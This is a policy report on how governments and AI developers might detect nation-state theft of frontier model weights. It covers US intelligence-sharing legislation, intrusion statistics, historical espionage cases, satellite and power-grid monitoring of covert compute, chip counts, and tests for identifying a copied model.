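Section 6601 of the intelligence act for fiscal 2026, which the U.S. Congress passed as part of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, became law on 18 December 2025. It requires the NSA's director to develop and publish guidance on defending AI technologies from theft by nation-states. The guidance must identify vulnerabilities, the parts of the supply chain that would most help a rival, and strategies for detecting attacks and recovering from them. Section 6601 sets no deadline, and the director may publish the guidance at a classified level, where a company without cleared staff couldn't read it. Because the section requires only general advice, the NSA could comply in full without telling a developer about a particular theft.

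The main proposal for sharing intelligence is section 701 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill that reached the Senate calendar on 20 May 2026. Within 180 days of enactment, the NSA's director would have to set up a three-year pilot programme, run by the Artificial Intelligence Security Center, to share intelligence and threat information with AI companies. The information could concern theft and distillation, as well as foreign adversaries' use of a company's products for influence campaigns, hacking, weapons design or surveillance, so the pilot would cover much of what a developer wants to know about a stolen model.

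A participant in the pilot must be a United States citizen, must develop, deploy or operate AI models or critical infrastructure for them, and must provide those services to an intelligence agency or the Defense Department. "Citizen" here presumably means an American company, since the committee's report says the pilot is for frontier AI developers.

The requirement to serve the government is more restrictive. Most large developers would probably meet it, since the White House says eight leading AI companies agreed in May to put their models on the military's classified networks. But NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. It allows waivers of up to a year, including for sharing threat intelligence. A developer that lost its contracts could lose its place in the pilot too, although its models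 would be just as attractive to thieves.

Participants could use the intelligence only to detect, prevent or limit malicious foreign activity that exploits access to American AI systems. They could share it only with other participants and intelligence agencies unless the NSA gave permission. A developer would need that permission, for example, to share a tip with university researchers who specialise in provenance tests.

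The Senate Intelligence Committee's report of 5 August also directs the head of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center and the FBI's head of counterintelligence to establish a joint strategy for AI companies and researchers. The strategy is to include threat intelligence, defensive briefings and two-way exchanges, with companies contributing voluntarily. The committee believes that faster security clearances, or one-time permission to see a particular secret, would greatly help, but it doesn't order either. Instructions in a committee report are not law, but agencies usually follow them because the committee helps decide their budgets.

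The report also asserts that foreign adversaries "have used or illicitly acquired" American AI capabilities for hacking, weapons design and other purposes. This is one of the few official statements about use, but it gives no cases, and the word "or" means it could refer only to the use of ordinary accounts and freely available models.

The House Intelligence Committee approved its own version on 20 July. According to its summary, the bill would write the Artificial Intelligence Security Center's role into law and expand it, strengthen requirements to share information on AI threats, and create a chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies. The summary does not mention a pilot like the Senate's. CyberScoop's *House intel bill includes provisions on state and local threat intelligence* describes a sharing pilot in the House bill, but for state and local governments.

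Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. The quickest route would probably be the annual defence bill, which included the previous year's intelligence act. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions of the defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Any bill Congress hasn't passed by early January lapses and must be reintroduced. Even if section 701 became law in December, the NSA would have until June 2027 to begin the pilot.

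### Why sharing would still be difficult

To address classification, the Senate Intelligence Committee tells the NSA in section 701 to write procedures for "tear lines", summaries at the end of a secret report that leave out anything revealing the source. Tear lines work well for warnings about hackers, because a company can block a suspicious address without knowing how the NSA found it. They probably work less well for stolen models, because the detail that identifies the model may also identify the source, as with the engineer's layer count, and such cases will need people with clearances.

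Privacy law limits sharing in both directions. A developer's logs contain its customers' conversations, and American law restricts what it may give the government without a court order or other legal process. One exception lets developers share data to protect their own rights and property, so they can more easily hand over the records of a few thousand fraudulent accounts than let the NSA search everyone's.

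The agencies face restrictions on collecting and circulating information about Americans, including American companies. An intelligence report about an employee helping a foreign service will normally leave out the person's name, and perhaps the company's, until an official asks for it and gives a reason. Section 701 would not authorise any new collection on Americans.

Companies may also prefer to keep quiet about a theft of weights, because it would show customers, investors and competitors that their security had failed. Anthropic and OpenAI have talked openly about distillation, but that is easier to disclose because the wrongdoing is someone else's and disclosing it supports policies they favour.

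Section 701 exempts whatever companies share from public records requests and preserves its trade secret protection. But it offers no immunity from lawsuits, and it doesn't clearly stop a department that buys a company's models from holding an admitted breach against the company. A company that sees a suspicious transfer but has no proof of theft might well investigate quietly for a few more weeks before reporting it, while the model becomes harder to trace abroad.

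### Allies and China

Public documents contain much less information about other countries. Under NSPM-11, the State Department must develop a strategy for sharing the DNI's findings on foreign AI with allies. Allied services could share a good deal of intelligence in return, especially where a rival rents computing power on their territory. But a French or British AI developer could not join the pilot in section 701.

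China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work, so on paper at least, a Chinese agency can demand a company's logs or its engineers' help, while the NSA has to look for willing partners. Feith also describes a Chinese system for acquiring technology through hackers, recruited experts, investors, research partners, suppliers and company insiders.

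## What can intercepted communications and human sources reveal?

As a stolen model moves from the developer's network to the people who will use it, the developer may notice the copying, and the owner of a server along the route may notice the traffic. The thieves then report to their superiors, engineers get the model running, and a ministry, company or army unit uses it. All these people leave records or write messages, and some may talk.

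### Leaving the developer's network

The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from the Google-owned security company Mandiant, covers break-ins the company investigated in 2025. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52 per cent of cases, and outsiders, such as the police or a security company, warned them in 34 per cent. In the other 14 per cent, the attackers announced themselves, typically to demand money. A state that has stolen a model has no reason to announce itself. Without the cases in which attackers did so, the share first noticed by outsiders rises to about 40 per cent.

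The median intrusion went undetected for 14 days, and the median espionage intrusion for 122 days. In 122 days, a thief could send out two terabytes at only 1.5 megabits a second, roughly the traffic of one video call. Limits on transfer rates are therefore less effective against a patient thief, unless the developer also watches for small, steady flows.

Some spies stay much longer. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy back door, lasted 393 days on average. Companies commonly keep their network logs for 90 days, so one that found such an intruder on day 393 would have no logs of the first ten months. *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's summary of the findings (Kutscher, 2026), adds that these groups hide in routers and similar devices that ordinary security software can't monitor, so investigators find little evidence of how far the intrusion went. A frontier developer presumably keeps better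 records than most companies, but it could still know that spies had been in its network without knowing whether they had taken the weights.

The true delay for espionage is probably longer than 122 days, because Mandiant can count only the break-ins that someone eventually discovered.

### Servers along the way

Hackers working for a state usually send stolen data through rented or hijacked computers in other countries. The owner of one of these computers may notice a very large transfer, and so may an intelligence agency that is already watching the hackers. The hackers normally encrypt what they send, so an observer can learn the size of the transfer and where it is going next, but not what it contains.

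According to longform.social's summary of Mandiant's figures, intrusions had lasted a median of 25 days when outsiders reported them, and nine days when victims found them themselves. The gap may exist simply because outsiders find the intrusions that victims have missed. Whatever the reason, the weights could be abroad well before an outsider's warning arrives. With the warning, the developer would still know where to look in its logs, and an agency might get its first clue to where the file went.

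### What spies write home

Spies have to report what they have obtained, and their superiors write back to ask for more. Anyone who can read these messages may learn about both the theft and the reason for it.

The best-known example is VENONA, an American programme to decipher Soviet telegrams, which US Army codebreakers began in February 1943. In *Venona*, their history of the programme, Haynes and Klehr write that officials found evidence of spying in the telegrams, but no sign that Moscow was seeking a separate peace. One of the first messages the codebreakers could read, sent from New York in 1944, showed that Soviet intelligence had infiltrated the atomic bomb project.

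American codebreakers on the Venona programme read their first Soviet message in 1946, after the Second World War had ended, according to RealClearHistory's *Venona's Revelation of Soviet Spy Ring* (2019). The Soviets used one-time pads, pages of random numbers that make a message unbreakable as long as nobody uses a page twice. The Americans could read some messages because the makers of the pads had printed some pages twice. By the time the programme closed in 1980, they had read parts of nearly 3,000 messages out of some 750,000, or about one in 250.

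Identifying the spies took even longer. In a cable of 10 April 1945, Moscow told its New York office that information on the bomb from a source called CHARLES was "of great value", and asked for more technical details. Investigators identified CHARLES as the physicist Klaus Fuchs only in 1949, the year the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. A British court jailed him in March 1950 on the basis of his confession, which meant the two governments did not have to reveal that they could read Soviet cables. The first translations were made public in July 1995, according to *The Venona Story*, the NSA's own history.

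After a four-year delay, a stolen AI model would usually be outdated. But identifying Fuchs in 1949 was still useful because he had become a senior scientist in Britain's own nuclear programme. A late intercept about a model theft could likewise expose an employee who still works for the developer and could otherwise steal the next model.

VENONA also shows why agencies store messages they can't read. Soviet spies had told Moscow about the programme by 1949, but Moscow couldn't take back telegrams that the Americans had already recorded. Storing messages to decrypt later is less likely to work with today's encryption, which is stronger and leaves less room for clerical mistakes. An agency now has a better chance of reading a message on the sender's or recipient's computer.

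### Engineers and users

Getting a stolen model to run probably takes more people than stealing it, and most of them are not trained spies. They ask for chips, argue about error messages, and complain when the software doesn't work with the model.

Access to the rival's network would be the best source, because an agency could compare the rival's file with the developer's original. An exact match would prove that the rival has the weights. If the rival had retrained or compressed the model, the files would no longer match, and experts would have to look for similarities between the two sets of weights.

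*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes hacking and human sources among the ways to learn how capable a secret project's models are. It notes that a model's capabilities are harder to assess when its owner uses it only internally than when outsiders can query it.

The victim may come across the stolen goods by accident once they are in use. This happened to AMSC, an American company that supplied electronics and control software for wind turbines. AMSC got 70 per cent of its revenue from one customer, Sinovel, China's largest turbine maker, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Chinese Wind Company Charged With Corporate Espionage*.

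Sinovel persuaded Dejan Karabasevic, who ran the automation engineering department of AMSC's Austrian subsidiary, to join it and bring the software. According to the US Department of Justice, he stole the source code on 7 March 2011 by secretly downloading it from a company computer in Wisconsin to one in Klagenfurt, where he worked. An engineer downloading his employer's code would have attracted little attention.

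In the same month, Sinovel abruptly refused large shipments from AMSC. AMSC learned why in June, after its technicians ran into an unexplained problem with a Sinovel turbine in the Gobi Desert. Bloomberg Businessweek's *China Corporate Espionage Boom Knocks Wind Out of U.S. Companies* (2012) recounts that the technicians copied the turbine's software and sent it to AMSC's research centre in Klagenfurt, which found that it appeared to be a stolen version of the company's own. The software also showed that Sinovel had complete access to the source code.

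AMSC discovered the theft within three months, but getting a conviction took far longer. Nearly two years later, AMSC believed the Chinese police had not even begun to investigate, according to Modern Power Systems. American prosecutors were in a stronger position because Sinovel had also put the stolen software into turbines in Massachusetts, and the turbines' American builders helped the prosecutors. Caixin Global's *Major Chinese Wind Power Firm Convicted of Stealing Trade Secrets* (2018) reported the conviction in January 2018, nearly seven years after the theft.

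AMSC's technicians could still access the customer's machines, and the stolen software was in turbines that a visitor could inspect. The victim of a model theft may have neither advantage. An AI developer has no technicians in a Chinese military data centre, and it would have a similar chance to inspect the stolen model only if the rival put the model, or something built from it, into a product that outsiders can use.

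Sinovel's refusal of the shipments was a clue, because a customer that suddenly stops buying something it still needs may have found another way to get it. Similarly, a rival that stops using its false accounts while its work continues without slowing may have obtained a copy of the model. It may also have switched to another developer's model or improved its own, so an agency would need an intercept or a human source to find out which.

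### What the model is for

In 2007 Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert that looked like a plain box from above. The next year American officials released photographs taken inside it that showed a nuclear reactor. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on controlling AI chips, cites the operation as an example of how intelligence agencies help enforce limits on dangerous technology.

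To learn what a model is being used for, an agency needs written or spoken evidence, such as an order, a budget request, a user's complaint, or an explanation from someone who was there. A photograph from inside a data centre would help much less, because the racks look the same whatever the model on them is doing. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about secret AI facilities, where insiders may know things that nobody could detect from outside.

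People who don't know their messages are being intercepted have little reason to deceive an eavesdropper, but they rarely explain what their colleagues already know. If an officer writes that "the new system" has cut a job from three weeks to two days, an agency learns that something works without learning what the job is. A human source can answer follow-up questions. In the early 1980s, a KGB officer whom the French called Farewell answered them about Soviet theft of Western technology.

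Few people are likely to know both where a stolen model came from and how it is used. The hackers know they took it from an American company, but they may never learn what happened to it. An analyst who uses it every day may believe it was developed in China. An agency with a source in only one of these groups could truthfully report that China had stolen a model, or that its army relied on a new one, without realizing that the two were the same.

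Plans are also easy to mistake for capabilities. An order to test whether the model can find flaws in power-grid software is good evidence of what a general wants, but it doesn't show that the model can find them or that anyone has attacked a grid.

### Few people know

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, thinks secret AI research that breaks a treaty would be harder for governments to detect than past weapons programmes, because it needs relatively few chips, and data centres and chips are the only inputs with a notable physical presence. But he estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, few enough for agencies to watch the most important ones.

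A stolen model is a harder target because running a model takes far fewer people than developing one. Suppose each person in the secret has a 1 per cent chance per year of giving it away to a foreign agency, by talking or by writing something careless. If 20 people know, the chance that at least one gives it away within a year is 18 per cent. If 300 know, it is 95 per cent. The 1 per cent is invented, and colleagues under the same security officer don't behave independently, but a state clearly gains a lot by keeping the circle small. It also loses some of the benefit, because a model that only 20 people may know about can't help many army units. The state can get round this by telling users a false story about the model's origin.

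If the engineers and users exchange messages only on a closed network, with no connection to the internet, an agency that intercepts ordinary communications won't pick them up. It would need a human source inside or access to the network itself.

### Travel restrictions

Researchers who travel to conferences can meet foreigners away from their own security services, but China has made such travel harder in 2026. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to go abroad. Employers have also asked researchers to hand in their passports, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*.

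Under further rules that took effect on 15 September, the authorities can stop citizens from leaving if they break technology export rules and endanger the country's "industrial or technological security" (AFP, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, The New Indian Express, 2026). Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also need approval to leave, even for short trips. 黃 (2026) notes in *怕都跑去美國？*, a Taiwanese summary of that report, that the requirement is not a blanket ban and may not apply to every restricted person's family.

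The extension to families makes it harder to encourage whistleblowers. Scher suggests that governments could guarantee asylum for them and their families, but such an offer is worth much less to an engineer whose children can't leave. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the same report, adds that the policy may push ambitious specialists to emigrate early in their careers. These emigrants would be easy to interview but would know little about secret work.

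The restrictions also make a useful sign less reliable. The paper on controlling AI chips suggests that agencies could watch a rival's AI researchers for changes in behaviour that point to a secret project. It used to be worth looking closer when a well-known researcher stopped appearing at foreign conferences, but now the researcher may simply not have got permission to attend.

The new travel restrictions probably affect intelligence about stolen models less than the headlines suggest. They mainly affect private companies, whereas a state would more likely give a stolen model to military or intelligence staff, who already had little freedom to travel. Some researchers who have lost their passports may also resent it, and resentment has led people to talk to foreign agencies in the past.

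### Money and false reports

Governments can pay people to come forward. Scher would model the payments on an American programme that gives whistleblowers who report financial fraud 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, warns that other countries may see such payments as bribing their citizens to defect. It also suggests that some people would report a secret project without payment because the technology frightens them.

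The American programme pays only after the authorities have collected a penalty, so an invented story normally earns nothing. But a report that a foreign army is running a stolen model will rarely lead to a penalty, so an agency would have to judge for itself whether to pay for it. That gives a dishonest source a reason to say whatever the agency seems to want. Lie detectors are of limited help because, as Scher acknowledges, scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

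Human sources can fabricate information even when they are not paid by results. An Iraqi refugee known as Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. American agencies relied on the story before the 2003 invasion, although they had almost no direct contact with him. He later admitted he had made it up.

A source's story about a stolen AI model is easier to check in one respect, because the developer can compare it with unpublished details such as the layer count. This would expose most fabricators. But a rival intelligence service that has the model could send a false source with correct technical details and an invented account of what the model is for. The developer could confirm the details but not the account.

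## Can a rival's use of computing power give a stolen model away?

A government can order its engineers to keep a stolen model secret, but running the model takes chips, which use electricity and give off heat. Other governments can look for all three without asking permission. Diplomats call this kind of monitoring "national technical means", a term from the arms treaties of the 1970s, under which the United States and the Soviet Union counted each other's missiles from space. Wasil and colleagues apply the term to AI and list satellite images, energy monitoring, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers.

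Most research on these methods is about enforcing a future AI treaty, so it concentrates on finding secret data centres and secret training. A state that steals a trained model can skip training, which is the most conspicuous stage of developing and using a model.

### How many chips a copy needs

An illustrative example shows how much a thief saves. Suppose the stolen model has 2 trillion parameters and each takes up one byte. The file is then 2 terabytes, all of which must fit in the memory of the chips that run the model. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them, which fill two ordinary AI servers, have about 2.26 terabytes. That is enough for one copy of the model and a little working space.

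Training the same model takes far more computing power. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and this one uses 100 billion. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so 50 trillion tokens of text require 6 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^25 operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the developer needs about 8,700 chips for 100 days, not counting experiments before the final run.

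Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips use about 26 kilowatts including cooling, roughly as much as 20 American households. H200s have the same power rating, so the table uses this figure for the example.

| What the rival runs | Chips | Power, including cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 copy | 16 | 26 kilowatts |
| 10 copies | 160 | 260 kilowatts |
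| 100 copies | 1,600 | 2.6 megawatts |
| 1,000 copies | 16,000 | 26 megawatts |
| 10,000 copies | 160,000 | 260 megawatts |
| The original training run | 8,700 | 14 megawatts |

The rival would have to run about 540 copies at once to use as many chips as the training did. A small group would need far fewer. Generating each token takes about two operations per active parameter, so 16 chips could in theory produce 32,000 tokens a second. Real systems are much slower because the chips spend much of their time fetching weights from memory. But even a tenth of that rate would give 100 analysts 32 tokens a second each, which is faster than they can read.

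A thief might be able to run a single copy of a stolen model without breaking even a very strict treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 16 H100 chips) outside monitored facilities. Parshall notes that the draft also limits the total memory of an unregistered cluster to 1,280 gigabytes, which 16 H200s would exceed. But if the thief compressed the model to half a byte per parameter, it would fit on eight H200s, which have 1,128 gigabytes between them and would be within both limits.

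### What satellites can see

Satellite images can show a data centre's cooling equipment, but not its chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares how well different methods detect data centres as they get smaller. It concludes that satellites reliably find sites above 10 megawatts, which it equates to about 10,000 H100s. Using Parshall's figure, which allows more for cooling, 10 megawatts would support about 6,000.

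A site of that size needs rows of cooling towers or large chillers, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. That combination stands out, because only 3 per cent of small and medium-sized American commercial buildings have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container that looks ordinary from the outside.

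The evidence for the 10-megawatt threshold is thin. It comes from a single classifier, which found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed the four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. They also think a state trying to hide a site could conceal 10,000 chips, and perhaps 100,000.

If the threshold is roughly right, a satellite would miss 100 copies of the stolen model but could find a site running 1,000. But a rival doesn't need to keep 1,000 copies in one place. Chips have to exchange results constantly during training, so developers prefer to put them close together, whereas copies of a finished model can work independently. A rival could spread them over dozens of sites or put them in an already known data centre.

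Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, has shown that outsiders can learn a lot about a known site from satellite images. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) studies one of China's largest AI data centres, which the chip-maker Huawei is building in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye bought high-resolution images, counted the cooling units, and used the amount of heat those units could remove to estimate the power capacity of the computers inside.

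The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. One zone has very few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that it probably doesn't contain powerful AI chips. In the other two, they found four finished buildings with dense cooling equipment and a total capacity of 286 megawatts.

They also looked for signs that the buildings were running. In one image, the fans on several cooling towers had coloured "ghosts", which meant the fans were turning. In another, there seemed to be water vapour above a tower. Images of the second building also showed cars parked in front. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the first building's operation to June 2025, the second's to May 2026 and the third's to August 2026. Together the three have 170 megawatts of capacity, and Epoch expects the fourth to start in December.

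Estimating computing power from megawatts is much less certain, because no image shows which chips are inside. Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it was selling about four months before the building opened. They estimated that there were about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. On the central estimate, Horinger has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

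Satellite images are good evidence that a large site exists and fair evidence that it is switched on. They don't show how hard the chips are working and show almost nothing about what the chips are being used for. Huawei's documents don't show that use either, since they describe servers for both training and inference. One copy of the stolen model would need about a five-thousandth of the computing power already running at Horinger, and 10,000 copies would need about twice as much as the site has.

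### Electricity and heat

Electricity meters can reveal much smaller sites than satellites can, and they show how busy a site is. Parshall finds that 16 chips on their own meter would be easy to spot in the United States, because they would use a lot of power day and night, while most businesses use much less when they are closed. In one sample, only 0.8 per cent of buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts had demand as steady as that of a group of AI chips.

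Utilities already catch hidden users of about this size. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing electricity at up to about 4,000 sites. Parshall estimates that each site used 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power leaving its substations with the power its customers' meters recorded, and looked for the source of the difference. It eventually reduced the theft by more than 80 per cent.

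BC Hydro owned the grid and wanted to find the growers, but a foreign agency would have to steal similar records from a country whose government may be hiding the chips. Wasil and colleagues list grid data obtained through espionage as a form of energy monitoring, but they think coarse measurements may reveal only large violations.

Even with perfect records, an agency could miss a small group of chips in a larger customer's building. Parshall assumes that the building would need to use at least five times as much power as the chips to hide them. For 16 chips, the building would need to use about 130 kilowatts, so a ministry, a university or a military base could hide them. He says that no meter on the grid would reveal such chips directly, and that inspectors would have to visit. His method would be more useful against a company or a criminal group in the defender's own country, or in a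 friendly one whose utilities would help.

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images promising because heat is difficult to mask. They also describe ways to hide it, such as building underground or pumping the heat into a large body of water. Someone looking for a single copy of a model would have to detect the amount of heat that 20 households give off, probably in a city.

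### Telling training from inference

Second-to-second changes in power use can also show what kind of work chips are doing. When thousands of chips train a model together, they calculate, pause to exchange results, and start again, usually about once a second, so the whole site's power use rises and falls with them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites the training of Meta's Llama 3.1, which made the data centre's consumption jump by tens of megawatts. During inference, servers handle separate requests that start and finish at different times, so power use has no such regular rhythm.

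Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a site's incoming power supply could detect the rhythm of training. The rhythm drifts as chips overheat or slow down, so they borrowed a method from sonar that astronomers also use to search for gravitational waves. It divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how much each frequency stands out in each frame. Then it looks for a tone that stays strong across frames while its frequency changes only gradually.

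The method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs when the operator wasn't trying to hide them. It raised a false alarm in 1 per cent of the five-minute periods in which the site was mainly doing inference. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so an innocent site would set off about three alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the periods into one test for the whole day, which wrongly flagged 3 out of 2,000 innocent sites.

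They then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only one, greatly varying how much work the chips did between pauses, worked well. Its best version escaped detection for a whole day in 13 per cent of runs. In a small experiment, training an equally good model this way took 93 per cent more computation. An operator could also smooth out the power with a large battery, unless the meter was between the battery and the chips.

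All these detection rates come from simulated data, because operators keep their real readings secret. Kimpson and colleagues also had to build their own model of what inference looks like. They warn that some ordinary inference, such as processing a large batch of documents, may have a similar rhythm to training.

Better evidence comes from real hardware, but it was collected at very close range. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the power use of a single H200 chip in 930 five-second samples. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy on AI models that were not in its training data. Their probe took ten million readings a second and was clamped to the chip's power cables, where a foreign agency is unlikely to be able to place one.

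A meter for the whole site can be slower, taking only two readings a second. But most American commercial smart meters record only every 15 minutes or every hour, so stolen billing records would be no use. Without a treaty that allowed inspectors to install a meter, an agency would have to hack into faster equipment at the site or on the grid nearby.

Even a perfect power reading could not identify a stolen model, because answering questions with it uses power in the same way as answering them with any other model of that kind. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on how much hidden computation a site could be doing, but Kimpson and colleagues say that total energy only weakly constrains an operator who is trying to deceive. A meter could be useful for showing that a rival is not training a large model at that site.

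### Counting chips

Another way to estimate a rival's computing power is to count the chips it has bought, made or smuggled. This shows what capacity exists, but not whether anyone is using it or for what. Epoch AI warns that its *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips, not who uses them, and most leading AI developers don't own the chips they rely on.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, compared with 72 per cent in the United States. It forecasts that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. These estimates depend heavily on customs records, which miss or misdescribe smuggled goods. In 2024 and 2025, for example, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to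 China.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, or roughly a third of the country's total. The 90 per cent confidence interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and news reports account for almost 300,000, and most of the uncertainty is about how much smuggling went undetected. Epoch thinks the authorities and journalists could have detected anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent of the diverted chips.

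C4ADS (2026), a Washington research organisation that investigates illicit networks, also traced diverted chips through trade and government records. It says its count is almost certainly too low because it covers only six months of government records and only chips that the documents explicitly mention.

Epoch's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories by the end of 2025. Smuggled chips bring the total to between 1.5 million and 2.8 million. The difference between the low and high totals is 150 times the 8,700 chips used to train the model in the example.

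*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, expresses the hope that the American government secretly has its own credible estimate of China's computing power. An agency with sources inside the smuggling networks could probably narrow the range of estimates, but it could never narrow it enough to notice 16 missing chips.

### A capability without a training run

Estimates of computing power are more useful for judging whether a rival trained a model itself. If a rival starts using a very capable model, and nobody can find the training run that should have produced it, perhaps the rival didn't train it. The developer of a stolen model is well placed to make this argument because it knows how much computation its own model took.

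The larger the missing training run, the stronger the argument. At the speed assumed in the example, the chips already running at Horinger could do the 3 × 10^25 operations in about 11 days. Using Epoch's highest and lowest estimates for the site, the range is six to 24 days. Outside observers would not notice a few weeks of training there, so the apparent absence of such a run in China is very weak evidence of theft.

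A run of 10^27 operations would be much harder to miss. It would take about 290,000 chips for 100 days, three and a half times as many as Horinger has. Cottier and Bye reviewed the main Chinese candidates and found only two sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. A Chinese developer would have to combine several of the country's largest sites, or occupy one for about a year. If China soon had a model that seemed to need a run that large, and no large site had been available to train it, theft would become a serious possibility.

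There are at least four explanations that don't involve stolen weights. One is better algorithms. Parshall uses a figure of threefold annual growth in algorithmic efficiency, so each year the same result takes about a third as much computation as the year before. After one year, matching the result of the run of 10^27 operations would take only 96,000 chips for 100 days. After two years it would take 32,000, which is less than the lowest estimate for Horinger. A rival that matches a model within weeks is therefore more suspicious than one that takes two years.

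DeepSeek's R1 is a good reason to be careful about inferring theft from an apparent shortage of computing power. When it came out in January 2025, few people had expected a Chinese company to come so close to the best American models with the chips DeepSeek was thought to have. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts R1's training at about 4 × 10^24 operations. At the speed in the example, that is less than 1,200 chips for 100 days, well within the reach of a company of DeepSeek's size. The model needed much less computing power than people had assumed, so there was no missing training run to explain.

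Distillation can also produce a sudden improvement with very little computation. If a company already has a model with 100 billion active parameters, perhaps one it downloaded legally, training it on 10 billion tokens of another model's answers takes 6 × 10^21 operations. A cluster of 256 chips could do that in about 16 hours, and satellites would not detect it.

A rival may also have trained its model abroad. Fortune (2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips there and take the results home. ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post report, says that rented foreign computing power gives China the equivalent of 1 million H100s this year and will provide 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Epoch's smuggling estimate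 excludes rented chips, so comparing a Chinese model only with the chips inside China may miss much of the computing power used to train it.

Renting is easier to check than the other explanations, because the data centre's owner has records of its customers and may be in a friendly country. But the customer may be a shell company, and ChinaTalk argues that Washington should require cloud providers to identify their customers. The American limits on Chinese companies' use of overseas chips that took effect in November may make renting a less likely explanation for future models, but not for models trained before then.

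Finally, the rival may have trained the model at home on chips that nobody has counted. The low and high ends of Epoch's smuggling estimate differ by enough chips for four training runs of 10^27 operations. Hiding all those chips in one place would be difficult, but a developer willing to wait could use fewer. Parshall calculates that about 20,000 H100s could complete such a run in two years, using 32 megawatts. He counts around fifty industrial sites in the United States, such as refineries and steel mills, that use enough power to hide a load of that size. China, which makes more than half the world's steel, surely has more. A developer could also divide the training among hundreds of small sites that exchange results only occasionally, though this would be less efficient.

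For China, then, a missing training run is weak evidence of theft unless the run would have been enormous and the country caught up very quickly. The likelihood of each other explanation depends on the case, and published research and procurement records can help an agency judge it. The agency should be slow to rule any of them out from satellite images and chip counts alone.

The inference works better against a smaller rival. Suppose a company known to have 500 chips and no large cloud contracts suddenly offers a service as good as the model in the example. Training such a model on its own chips would have taken nearly five years. Better algorithms might cut that to a year or two, but the company probably started from someone else's model. It may have downloaded one legally, distilled one, or bought a stolen copy. Counting its chips won't show which, but investigators can query the model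 because the company sells access to it.

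## Can questioning a suspect model show that it is a copy?

A developer that suspects a rival of selling a copy of its model can buy access to the rival's model and question it, but interpreting the answers is harder. Capable models agree on most questions because they answer correctly and were trained on much of the same text. A useful test has to look for agreement that would be very unlikely between unrelated models.

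### Stating the problem

Researchers use a hypothesis test to judge whether a suspect model, T, was derived from a developer's source model, S. The null hypothesis is that T is independent of S. The tester computes a score that tends to be higher for related models and declares a match if the score passes a threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of unrelated models that pass, and the detection rate is the share of real derivatives that pass. A stricter threshold lowers both rates.

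Some tests also give a p-value, the probability that an unrelated model would score at least as high as the suspect. If the tester declares a match only when the p-value is 0.01 or less, the false-positive rate is 1 per cent.

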